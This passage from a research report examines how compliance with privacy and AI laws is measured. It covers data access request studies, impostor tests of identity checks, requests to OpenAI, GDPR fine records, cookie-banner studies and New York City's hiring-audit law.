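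Later papers report these response rates differently. Samarin and colleagues list an 89% response rate for Urban and colleagues' June round, because 32 of the 36 companies sent some reply. Van Kempen and colleagues list 58% for the same work, which is the share of companies that finished handling the request. They also give Bufalieri and colleagues' response rate as 71% rather than 65%. The 71% figure matches the original counts if refusals count as responses and the nine unreachable organisations are left out (225 of 317).

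Van Kempen and colleagues' study had an unusually good list of companies to test, because California requires data brokers to register with the state. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents a right of access similar to the GDPR's, with a normal deadline of 45 days. Of the 454 brokers that received a request, 195 (43%) never answered, although 69 of those had confirmed receiving it. 51.5% answered on time. Most of the brokers that answered said they had no data on the researcher, and 22 supplied some.

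Even with a register, the researchers had to decide which brokers to count. They left out 29 that they considered noncompliant but could not test properly, including some whose websites were down or whose email addresses did not work. Counting those 29 as failures would lower the on-time rate to about 48%.

The brokers' own figures look better. According to *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), brokers that publish statistics on access requests report fulfilling 73% of the requests, but 45% of the 522 registered brokers report no requests of any kind. The 73% also appears to be a share of requests rather than of brokers. If so, the few companies that receive very large numbers of requests could dominate it.

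### Checking an answer against known data

A researcher who already knows some of the data a company holds can check whether its response to an access request includes that data. Samarin and colleagues did this with phones that recorded everything an app sent over the internet, including encrypted traffic. They started with 160 popular apps and kept the 109 whose privacy policies mentioned the CCPA, since they could not be sure the law covered the others. They used each app for 15 to 20 minutes and then asked its developer for their data.

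Eighty of the 109 developers (73%) gave a substantive response. Of these, 69 supplied data, eight replied that they held none, and three told the researchers to look in their account profile. Of the 68 that supplied specific pieces of data, only nine disclosed everything the researchers had seen the app collect. Fifty-five left out identifiers, such as the code advertisers use to recognise a phone, and 21 left out location data. Seven of the eight developers that claimed to hold nothing had in fact collected data, including one whose app had sent the phone's precise location. In total, ten of the 109 developers (9%) gave an answer that matched their app's traffic.

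That figure depends partly on how the researchers read the law. Many apps contain code from advertising and analytics companies, and the researchers treated data sent only to those companies as also collected by the developer, who may never have held a copy. But the true number of omissions may be higher if the recordings missed some of what the apps collected.

An easier test is to keep a diary of one's own activity and compare it with the company's answer. Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023), in *Needle in the Haystack*, tested 27 websites and apps, using most of them for about a month and noting what they did. Six services never answered. AliExpress's answer lacked saved products and search history, and Instagram's lacked comments and likes. Google's answer for an invented user contained no Chrome data, even though that user had browsed with Chrome, while its answer for a real user included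 browser history.

A company may leave out an item because it does not hold it, so a missing item is not always a breach. WhatsApp's answer contained no messages, but an end-to-end encrypted service may have none to hand over. Signal, another messaging app in the study, says it has no access to its users' messages.

It is harder to tell whether an answer is complete. Pöhn and colleagues compared Amazon's answer with their notes and judged that it seemed complete. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) reached a different conclusion about Amazon using two people's real accounts, which dated from 2006 and 2008. It compared the answers that seven large services gave in November 2018 and November 2023. Amazon's later answer contained 44 new files with old content, such as orders from 2012 and viewing history from 2014. Apple's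 later answer also contained old records that were missing in 2018, some of them from 2011. Both companies' 2018 answers had therefore been incomplete, but the users could not have known this from those answers alone.

This comparison reveals an omission only if the company later discloses what it left out. If Amazon had omitted the same files both times, the researchers would not have noticed. Microsoft's omission was easier to detect because its answer lacked even the details the user had entered when registering.

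An incomplete answer can easily pass a check against the items a requester already knows about. Suppose a company leaves out a random 10% of the items it holds, and the requester knows of 20 items. The chance that all 20 appear in the answer is 0.9^20, or about 12%. In practice the chance may be much higher, because omissions are unlikely to be random. Users know what they bought and posted, but they rarely know what a company inferred about them or bought from someone else. If the company leaves out only data the requester doesn't know about, the answer will always pass. Urban and colleagues concluded that they needed direct access to companies' databases to check whether the companies had disclosed everything.

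### Data sent to impostors

An organisation may answer a subject access request quickly and fully but send the data to the wrong person. Bufalieri and colleagues identified 51 organisations that asked for no further proof of identity when a request came from the email address registered to the account. They then created nearly identical addresses, for example with one extra letter, and used them to request the data belonging to the original address. Nineteen of the 51 organisations sent the data.

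At least ten of the nineteen had noticed that the addresses did not match. Some first replied that they held nothing under the new address, then sent the data when the researchers pointed them to the original one. One organisation also changed the account's login details to the false address. Another, which did not release the data, deleted the account without telling its owner.

Asking for an identity document did not help much. The researchers took one of their own documents, blacked out everything except the name and date of birth, blurred the image, and sent it to 25 organisations that required identification. Twenty-one accepted it, and the other four accepted a blurred copy with nothing blacked out. These organisations probably could not tell a real document from a forged one.

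Other teams had similar success. Bufalieri and colleagues cite attacks that obtained data from 24% of 150 organisations, from 15 of 55 in Belgium, and from 10 of 14 in Germany. The weakness is older than the GDPR. Birrell and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which a quarter of websites gave out information when the request came from an email address that did not match the account.

However, stricter checks require people to hand over more data to find out what a company already has. In van Kempen and colleagues' study, 45 brokers asked for sensitive information such as a Social Security number, a copy of an identity document or a selfie, and 16 of them never answered. Of six brokers that asked for a full Social Security number, only two responded. Researchers who score only speed and completeness will give high marks to organisations that hand data to anyone who asks.

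### Ethics, and requests through a delegate

Test requests take up employees' time, and the employees usually do not know that they are part of a study. Urban and colleagues did not tell the companies about their study because knowing might have changed the companies' responses. Researchers usually defend such requests by saying that they are exercising a right they have. Samarin and colleagues spent more than a year considering the ethics of their study. They wrote only to companies that had said they would answer CCPA requests, and argued that the public interest in knowing whether the law works outweighed the burden on those companies.

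Impersonation is harder to justify, since a successful test could expose a stranger's data. Bufalieri and colleagues avoided this by attacking only their own accounts, and they told the affected organisations about the flaws afterwards. They did not name the organisations publicly or report them to the authorities. This protected users from copycat attacks but left them unaware of the risk.

European courts have also considered when a request is abusive. Mondaq describes a March 2026 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice about a man who subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician rejected the request. Researchers who open accounts only to test the response act similarly, so any limits on abusive requests could affect them.

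New accounts are of little use for studying a dentist, a city council, or how a company has kept records over many years. Researchers need volunteers who have a real history with the organisation, and many volunteers give up. In a German campaign about the credit-scoring agency SCHUFA, people made 30,000 requests, but only about 4,000 were completed and shared with the organisers.

*Amplifying Privacy* (Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier, 2021) proposes that volunteers delegate their right of access to a researcher. Each volunteer signs a form authorising the researcher to write to particular organisations on their behalf. The messages go through a mailbox that the volunteer can read at any time, and the volunteer can step in or stop a request. In a Dutch pilot in 2018, one researcher contacted 116 organisations for ten people. Each request took the volunteer about 20 minutes, compared with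 an hour or more in earlier studies, though it took the researcher 90 minutes rather than 60.

Eighty-one percent of the organisations responded. The share that answered adequately and on time was 51%, compared with an average of 33% in earlier studies. The researchers could not tell whether delegation or the newly applicable GDPR explained the improvement. Pooling requests also helps researchers check whether answers are complete, because they can compare what different people receive from the same company.

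An organisation that checks identities carefully has good reason to be wary of a delegate, who asks for data on another person's behalf. Many organisations in the pilot doubted that delegation was legal, and the researcher had to quote the Dutch Civil Code to persuade them. Some asked for further proof even though they had received signed consent and identity documents for both people. A few contacted the volunteers directly and pleaded with them to withdraw.

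### Requests to AI developers

Several people have used the right of access to ask OpenAI what data it holds about them. The most detailed public account of such a request is the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. They were dissatisfied with the response and complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to the Irish commission.

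OpenAI eventually supplied the person's data but said that its training data was not organised by person and had no index like a search engine's. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of someone. A search for the person's verified email address found no match. The regulator asked the person to say if they were still dissatisfied, received no reply, and closed the case in May 2025, almost 23 months after the original request. It did not rule on whether OpenAI's answer was complete.

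The email search is weak evidence that the training data contained nothing about this person, because most web pages that mention someone do not include their email address. The test against known data is also difficult to apply here, since people may know which public pages mention them but not whether OpenAI used those pages.

A similar dispute arose after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. The privacy campaign group noyb filed a complaint in Austria. Verdict reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's answer to the man's access request covered only the data in his ChatGPT account and not what the company had used for training. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator by January 2025 and was still pending 19 months after filing.

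In Poland, Olejnik's *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023) accused OpenAI of failing to honour his right of access, among other breaches. On his blog, he describes OpenAI's replies as ambiguous and at times contradictory. He writes that the company at one point tried to comply by stopping ChatGPT from generating information about him, which he had not asked for.

These are allegations, but AESOP Academy (2026) reports that Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts have since found OpenAI's access and deletion procedures inadequate. They made the finding in May 2026, in an investigation of early ChatGPT models.

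The scope of the right is also unclear. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a language model itself counts as personal data, people have a right of access to what it stores about them. A developer could prompt the model for information about the person, or let the person suggest prompts. The developer would have to warn them that the model may invent answers and that nobody can extract everything it has stored. Such an answer could not be complete, even if the developer was trying to comply.

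Together these cases suggest that OpenAI found it much easier to retrieve account data than training data. They cannot be used to estimate a compliance rate, because they include only people who were unhappy enough to complain. They also concern only personal data, and the GDPR does not entitle anyone to ask how a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities.

### Who has a right to ask

All of these experiments depend on people outside a company having a legal right to request information from it. The law required each organisation to answer, so researchers could write to hundreds of them and treat silence as a potential violation. An AI developer may have no duty to answer a letter about its safety tests, so its silence may not indicate a violation.

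The AI laws give most rights to request information from developers to regulators, such as the AI Office, which can make formal requests. The main exception is Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires developers to give certain information to companies that build a model into their own systems. A researcher who built a product on a model could test whether its developer meets that duty. To run the same experiment on risk assessments or safety test results, outsiders would need a right to request them.

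## Enforcement records, and whether fines changed cookie notices

Crawls and access requests find potential violations, whereas a data protection authority fines a company only after investigating and ruling that the company broke the law. A list of fines therefore has high precision, although courts overturn some decisions. Its recall is unknown and probably very low, because a violation appears on the list only if someone notices it, the authority takes up the case and imposes a fine, and someone publishes the result.

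### Who compiles the records

A complaint shows only that someone believes a company broke the law, whereas a decision records the authority's conclusion and may end in a warning, a reprimand or an order instead of a fine. Authorities report their activity every year, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) publishes combined figures.

No official list covers every decision. *GDPR Report 2024* (2024), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), refers readers to two private collections. The law firm CMS runs the Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, and noyb runs GDPRhub, a wiki that summarises decisions.

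The table compares totals from the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*, which gives the EDPB's latest annual count.

| Source | Period | Number of fines | Total amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | From May 2018, published July 2024 | Over 6,680 | About €4.2 billion |
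| DLA Piper | May 2018 to 10 January 2026 | Not given | €7.1 billion |
| CMS | 2018 to 1 March 2026 | 2,685 | About €6.11 billion |
| GRC Report, from the EDPB | 2025 only | 2,161 | €1.145 billion |

CMS added 440 fines to its Enforcement Tracker in the year to March 2026, about a fifth of the number the authorities reported for 2025. The authorities' counts total more than 8,800 fines even without most of 2024, so the tracker probably contains no more than about a third of all fines.

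The amounts are closer because large fines attract publicity, but one case can shift them. CMS's total rose by €487.6 million in a year that included a €530 million fine on TikTok, so CMS must also have removed or reduced some older fines. CMS's list of the ten largest fines omits Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon, which would rank second. That omission would explain most of the gap between the CMS and DLA Piper totals.

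Companies have also paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines that Ireland's authority has imposed, because a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

### A count of fines also measures the regulator

Suppose 400 companies break the law in one country and 100 in another. If the first country's authority fines 1% of its violators and the second's fines 10%, the first country will record four fines and the second will record ten. Anyone who used the number of fines to rank the countries by compliance would wrongly rank the first country higher.

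Differences between real authorities are at least this large. Spain accounts for 1,048 of the 2,685 fines in the Enforcement Tracker. CMS suggests several reasons unrelated to how Spanish companies behave: some authorities publish fines of a few hundred euros while others publish only large ones, some have more staff working on cases, and some, such as Sweden's, prefer to begin with advice or a reprimand. There are also more fines than companies fined, because some companies are fined repeatedly. Spain's authority has fined one telecommunications provider more than 80 times.

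Slovakia's authority issued 542 fines in 2025, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. They totalled €468,953, or about €865 each. Ireland's authority issued four fines, totalling nearly €531 million. CMS does not mention Slovakia among the countries with many published fines, so its database probably lacks most of Slovakia's.

*The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) analysed 294 cases and warned that many came from Spain and that German decisions were probably under-represented. Some authorities had published detailed decisions, and others only short press releases. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, describes interviews with case officers at the UK's data protection authority. According to the interviews, limited resources affected which cases the authority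 pursued and made it prefer cooperation to confrontation.

Enforcement records are still biased when they count other corrective measures as well as fines. According to the European Commission, German authorities adopted 3,261 decisions imposing corrective measures in 2022, while the Dutch authority adopted 17. The number of violations by companies is unlikely to differ between the two countries by a factor of about 190.

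The records also depend on who complains. According to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), noyb's cases led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines imposed between 2018 and 2023. If noyb had chosen other targets, the list of Europe's largest offenders might look different.

### How many complaints end in a fine

The 1.3% in that title is an average for 2018 to 2023 and covers both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. The Commission's figures give a similar share of roughly 1.2%, based on 6,680 fines and more than 100,000 complaints a year over about five and a half years. If complaints have continued at that rate, the 2,161 fines in 2025 equal at most about 2% of that year's complaints.

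The share varies widely by country. noyb puts it at 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. Ireland's authority received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*, and issued its four fines after large inquiries. One such inquiry can cover every European user of a service, so the ratio of fines to complaints is a poor measure of how many people an authority's work affects.

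In the other 98% or 99% of cases, some companies had still done something wrong, and some faced consequences. Several authorities told the Commission that they considered most complaints trivial or unfounded, but more than 20,000 complaints ended in a settlement that satisfied the complainant, and others led to a reprimand or an order. noyb, an organisation that regularly files complaints and wants more fines, says that most of its own cases take years and end in a settlement or a dismissal.

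We can't calculate a compliance rate from the 1.3% either, because the denominator includes only cases that reached an authority, and few people who click "reject" ever find out whether the website complied.

### What data protection officers expect fines to do

Data protection officers monitor compliance inside companies, so they can see conduct that crawls miss. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that fines on other organisations would influence their company too.

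These answers are predictions about how managers would react. Data protection officers may also have an interest in saying that fines matter, since the threat of one helps them argue for staff and money. Recruitment is another weakness, at least in a later survey, noyb (2026), which found its 510 respondents in July 2025 through noyb's own social media accounts and weekly newsletter. The newsletter had more than 13,000 business subscribers, according to PPC Land. People who follow a privacy campaign group may take the law more seriously than their colleagues elsewhere.

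Still, the 61.5% figure can be checked against behaviour. If fines on other companies matter, cookie notices should improve even on sites that no authority has contacted, and most where enforcement is most visible. Two large studies looked for this pattern and reached different conclusions.

### Two studies of the reject button

In *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) studied sites in the UK and the 30 countries of the European Economic Area. They took the 10,000 most popular sites under each country's own domain, such as .fr for France, or as many as existed in small countries. They successfully crawled 254,148 sites in August and September 2024 and found a cookie notice on 67% of them.

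A notice met the study's minimum standard if its first screen had accept and reject options of similar visual prominence, no box was ticked in advance, and visitors could choose which purposes to allow, either on that screen or through a settings option. Only 15% of notices passed. The most common failure was a missing reject option (56%), followed by missing detailed choices (30%) and a reject option that was harder to see than the accept option (24%).

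The visual test greatly lowers measured compliance in some countries. In Denmark, 72% of notices had a reject option on the first screen, the highest share of any country, but only 17% met the full standard.

In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) studied change over time, which a single crawl cannot show. They chose 11,364 sites, up to 500 per country, that had archived copies for the whole period from September 2018 to September 2024. For each of 25 dates, they loaded the old page in a browser using files from HTTPArchive, which records millions of pages every month. Where files were missing, they tried the Wayback Machine, another web archive. They then ran an extended version of the ETH Zurich crawler on the replayed page.

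Of these sites, 2,479 had a notice throughout. The number offering both accept and reject options rose from 73 (2.94%) to 760 (30.66%). Unlike the count by Nouwens and colleagues, this one includes reject options on any layer of the notice, including a settings screen.

| | Nouwens and colleagues | Dimova and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites | 254,148 in 31 countries | 11,364 in 30 countries |
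| Dates | August to September 2024 | 25 dates, September 2018 to September 2024 |
| Pages | Live, visited from Denmark | Archived, recorded from the US |
| Notices behind the headline rate | 169,901 | 2,479 that were present throughout |
| Standard | Equally visible accept and reject on the first screen, detailed choices, nothing pre-ticked | Accept and reject on any layer |
| Share that passed in 2024 | 15% | 30.66% |
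| Measure of enforcement | Whether the authority had issued guidance or fines | Number of cookie cases, and whether the authority had issued guidance |
| Result | Guidance: 2.8 percentage points more compliance; fines: no detectable effect | Correlation of 0.42 with cases and 0.62 with guidance |

Nouwens and colleagues found a reject option on the first screen of 45% of notices. Dimova and colleagues counted reject options on any layer of the notices in archived pages and found only 30.66%, although this looser standard should have produced a much higher share. Replaying old pages probably explains part of the difference. When Dimova and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand, their program had found only 53.2% of the notices, and it may have missed buttons for similar reasons. Their sample also leaves out every site that put up its first notice after 2018, and newer notices may be better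 designed.

The measured rise in reject buttons over six years is more reliable than the measured level, provided the program missed a similar share of the buttons each year. The share of known suppliers' notices that it missed rose from 41.49% to 49.59%, a change far too small to produce a tenfold increase in reject buttons. Most earlier crawls from around 2020 found reject options on fewer than 10% of notices, which also suggests a rise.

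### Why the same pattern looks weak in one study and strong in the other

Nouwens and colleagues compared how well different factors predicted whether an individual site complied. The consent management platform explained 17.8% of the variation, guidance 0.8% and popularity 0.1%. A history of fines made no statistically significant difference. They found little evidence that guidance or fines had affected compliance.

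However, a factor can matter a lot and still explain very little variation between individual sites. Their own results by country show this. They mark 17 countries where regulators have issued both guidance and fines, and compliance in those countries averages about 18%. In the other 14 countries it averages about 11%. Suppose half of all sites are in each group. The overall average is then 14.5%, and each group is 3.5 percentage points away from it. The share of variation that the difference explains is

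0.035² ÷ (0.145 × 0.855) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

Even if guidance and fines had raised compliance by more than half, they would explain only about 1% of the variation in compliance, because most of the variation is between sites in the same country. Across the 31 countries, the correlation between compliance and having both guidance and fines is about 0.54, close to the 0.62 that Dimova and colleagues report for guidance. The two datasets are therefore much more consistent with each other than the conclusions drawn from them are.

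The way Nouwens and colleagues separated the effects of platforms and regulators may also understate the regulators' influence. If an authority persuades a platform to change its default notice, as the ICO did in the UK, a regression that controls for the platform attributes the resulting change in compliance to the platform. This is plausible in countries where websites tend to use local software. The French platform tarteaucitron had a compliance rate of 54%, and Italy's iubenda had 48%.

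However, the regression may overstate the effect of platforms, because companies choose which one to use. A firm that wants to comply may pick a stricter product and configure it carefully. The regression also appears to cover all 270,369 sites the team tried to visit, including those with no notice. Those sites have no platform and cannot pass the standard, so including them would raise the share of variation that platforms explain.

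Nouwens and colleagues use a crude variable for fines, which does not distinguish a country with one fine from a country with dozens. They warn in a footnote that no complete official dataset exists and that their result does not prove fines are ineffective. "No detectable effect" is a fair description of what they found.

### What a correlation across 23 countries can show

Dimova and colleagues found 287 decisions on GDPRhub that mentioned cookies. They then compared 23 countries by the number of cases, whether the authority had published guidance, and the share of notices with a reject option. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

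With only 23 countries, both correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.71 for cases and from 0.28 to 0.82 for guidance. The September 2024 rates in the study's country table reproduce both published correlations. Using each country's average over the six years instead lowers the correlation with cases to 0.38, which is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation with guidance is more robust. For example, the two studies classify Sweden and Portugal differently, but switching both countries' classifications leaves the correlation at 0.62.

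Even a precise correlation would not show that enforcement caused websites to add reject buttons. Most of the countries without guidance are in central and eastern Europe, where authorities, websites and the advertising business may differ from those in western Europe in many other ways. Dimova and colleagues acknowledge that economic conditions, national attitudes to privacy and companies' concern for their reputation probably matter too.

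Timing is also a problem. Austria's and Belgium's guidance dates from 2023, so it cannot explain earlier practices on Austrian and Belgian websites. The case counts cover the whole period, so they include some cases that came after the improvements they are supposed to explain.

The bias in enforcement records also affects the results directly. GDPRhub had no cookie cases from Slovakia, and Dimova and colleagues describe the Slovak authority as inactive. They attribute the country's high rate of reject buttons (42.74%) to spillover from other countries. But the Slovak authority fined companies in a larger share of its cases than any other authority in the EU. Perhaps none of those fines concerned cookies, or perhaps nobody added them to GDPRhub.

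Denmark had 15 cookie cases and no recorded cookie fines, yet it had the highest share of reject buttons, 60.61%. This is hard to explain if fines were the main cause. Austria and Germany also had above-average shares and no recorded cookie fines. Guidance, orders and public criticism may have been enough in these countries.

Vincent Toubiana, a co-author of the study, works for CNIL, the French authority whose sanctions the study credits with a large effect. He has expert knowledge of the subject but also an interest in the answer. Others can check the correlations because the country figures are public, but the interpretation of the French case needs more caution.

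### France in 2022

On 31 December 2021, CNIL sanctioned Google and Meta because their notices had no reject button on the same layer as the accept button. If the sanctions worked, French notices should have changed soon afterwards, and by more than notices elsewhere.

French cookie notices did change after the fines. Dimova and colleagues report that 16.08% more French sites had a reject option by March 2022, and a further 21.69% by September. They suggest that some owners acted immediately and others waited until April, when Google announced that it would redesign its own notice. They saw no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendations in 2020, or after its grace period for following them ended in March 2021. Sanctions therefore seem to have led more French sites to add a reject option when guidance alone had not, although guidance had the stronger correlation across countries.

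Only 81 of the French sites had a notice throughout, and 34 of those had a reject option in September 2024, so a handful of sites could noticeably change the size of the jump. The study's definition of compliance could also hide part of the effect. It counted a site as compliant even if the reject button was on the settings screen, so it would not record an improvement when a site moved the button to the first screen, as CNIL wanted.

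A fair test also needs a comparison group, because reject buttons were spreading across Europe in 2022. Czech and Slovak notices followed the same pattern as French ones, with peaks around 2022 and 2024. Across all countries, the rise from December 2023 to September 2024 was slightly larger than the rise in 2022 (8.82% against 7.5%), and Dimova and colleagues could not attribute the later rise to a single cause. Rises of this size can evidently happen without a new sanction as prominent as the one against Google.

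One solution is to subtract the change in other countries from the change in France. But if the French sanctions also frightened companies abroad into changing their notices, the subtraction would understate the sanctions' effect. Google itself changed its notice across the EU.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) faced a similar difficulty with an earlier French fine, the €50 million that CNIL imposed on Google in January 2019. It compared visits by EU users with visits by other users to the same 1,104 websites over 83 weeks, which controls for anything that affects all of a site's visitors equally. The study measured traffic, not compliance, and it warns that the timing of a fall in traffic does not establish that the fine caused it, since a single event leaves too many other possible explanations.

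The jump in France is reasonable evidence that the sanctions prompted some sites to act, mainly because it came so soon after them and because the earlier guidance had no visible effect. It does not give a reliable estimate of how many sites acted because of the sanctions.

### noyb's warnings to OneTrust customers

noyb's campaign offers a better comparison, because it warned some sites and left similar ones alone. In March 2021 it scanned sites that used OneTrust, one of the largest consent management platforms. On 31 May it sent draft complaints to the owners of 516 sites and gave them 30 days to fix their notices before it would go to the authorities.

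noyb (2021) reports that companies remedied 42% of the violations, 1,028 in total, but that 82% of companies had not fully complied. It filed complaints against 422 of the 516 sites, so only 94, or 18%, had fixed everything. Dimova and colleagues misread this account when they write that 42% of the sites had fixed their problems by August. The error is understandable because noyb also reports that 42% of the companies without a reject option added one.

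Of the companies that had pre-ticked boxes, 68% removed them, but only 18% of companies added an easy way to withdraw consent. noyb separately examined 36 major sites, including Amazon, Google and Facebook, and none agreed to fix its notice. A warning from a campaign group seems to have had less effect on the companies with the most to lose if more users refused cookies.

In the last round of OneTrust complaints, companies fixed only 24% of violations, even though they had a longer period of 60 days, according to noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners*. noyb filed another 226 complaints and described the remaining sites as hopeless cases. The rate probably fell because the more willing companies had already acted.

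In October 2022, noyb repeated its scan and could compare 1,631 sites with their state in March 2021. It had warned 483 of them and never contacted the other 1,148. noyb's *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022) reports that 56% of all the sites had improved, including 543 of those it had not contacted. The remaining improvements must belong to the sites it had warned, which gives the following comparison:

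| Group | Sites | Improved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warned by noyb | 483 | About 370 | About 77% |
| Never contacted | 1,148 | 543 | 47% |

The difference of about 30 percentage points suggests that a direct warning helped, but noyb did not choose the sites at random. It mostly warned the most visited sites, whose operators may have had more staff and more reason to fear a complaint. Some of these sites might have improved without a warning.

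noyb attributes the improvement among sites it never contacted to deterrence. They had heard about the complaints, it argues, and acted to avoid one, although it also credits CNIL's action against Google. But every site in the comparison had a violation at the start, so the scan could detect sites that got better and had little chance of detecting a site that went from good to bad. Most of the improved sites had also fixed only some of their problems. Of the 1,148 that noyb had not contacted, only 78 fully complied. And 2,041 of the 3,672 sites from the first scan are missing from the comparison, for example because they had closed or changed platform.

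OneTrust's response is another possible cause. noyb says the company alerted its customers and changed its standard settings to meet the complaints. Dimova and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that platforms showed little response to enforcement, partly because no major platform reached about 90% compliance. That test is too demanding, because a new default may not change notices that customers have already configured. In their data, the share of OneTrust notices with a reject option rose from 33.33% in March 2021 to 47.47% in December 2022. The rise is consistent with a change in defaults, direct pressure on site owners, or both.

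When noyb published the second scan, the authorities had not yet decided any of the complaints it had filed in August 2021, so these sites were not reacting to fines in their own cases. A study that looked only for fines would have recorded no enforcement against them and might have concluded that they improved without any pressure.

Researchers will be able to make fewer comparisons for frontier AI developers. In the EU, the AI Office supervises all providers of general-purpose models, so researchers can't study whether compliance varies with national differences in enforcement. Archived copies of safety frameworks could still show what each developer changed after an enforcement action, and when, but only in the documents it publishes.

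## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require audits of commercial AI systems, so it gave researchers an early chance to measure compliance with an AI law. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool is in use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

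### What the law requires and whom it covers

A bias audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

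US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish results far below 0.8 and still comply in full.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. One bases its decisions 50% on the score, 30% on an interview and 20% on references. The other gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and references 30%. The law covers only the first employer's use of the software.

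Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The researchers started with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers found in a pilot search for audits. They removed companies far from New York and randomly sampled 391 of the remaining 511.

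The students had an hour of training and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers told them to save anything that might be relevant and then checked what they saved. Only 31% of the records that students marked as possible audit reports were actual audit reports. The magazine *Consumer Reports* also emailed the employers and received 26 replies, which revealed two audit reports that the students had missed.

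| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

The figure of 18 out of 391 (5%) probably overstates even the share of employers that publish audits. The pilot search had found audit reports from 14 employers. If all 14 stayed on the list of 511, about 11 of them would be in the final sample (14 × 391 ÷ 511). More than half of the 18 reports may therefore have come from employers whose audits the researchers had already found.

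### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

A student who finds no audit on an employer's website can call this a violation only if they know that the employer used a hiring tool for jobs in New York, that the tool relied on machine learning or a similar technique, and that its output carried enough weight in the hiring decision for the law to apply. The student might learn from an application form which software the employer uses, but no website shows how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. The employer decides for itself whether that weight is enough.

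Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the right-hand column below shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

| What the employer did | Would this break the law? |
| --- | --- |
| Used no such tool | No |
| Used a tool without having heard of the law | Yes, if the law covered the tool |
| Used a tool and decided that the law did not cover it | Only if the employer was wrong |
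| Used a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| Commissioned an audit and kept the results private | Yes, if it went on using the tool |
| Commissioned an audit and sent notices by email or post | Not by its choice of how to send notices |
| Put the documents where investigators could not find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be easy to find |

The study therefore cannot determine what share of the employers covered by the law complied with it. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had published an audit. The compliance rate for publishing audits would be 5% if the law covered all 267 and 100% if it covered only those 14.

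The numerator is uncertain too, because an employer may publish an audit voluntarily. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Early in the paper, Wright and colleagues write that research can measure a compliance rate but not a non-compliance rate. They are more accurate in their results section, where they make no claim about the percentage of employers that comply.

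Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply with the law. A student searching this company's website could not have distinguished it from one that ignored the law.

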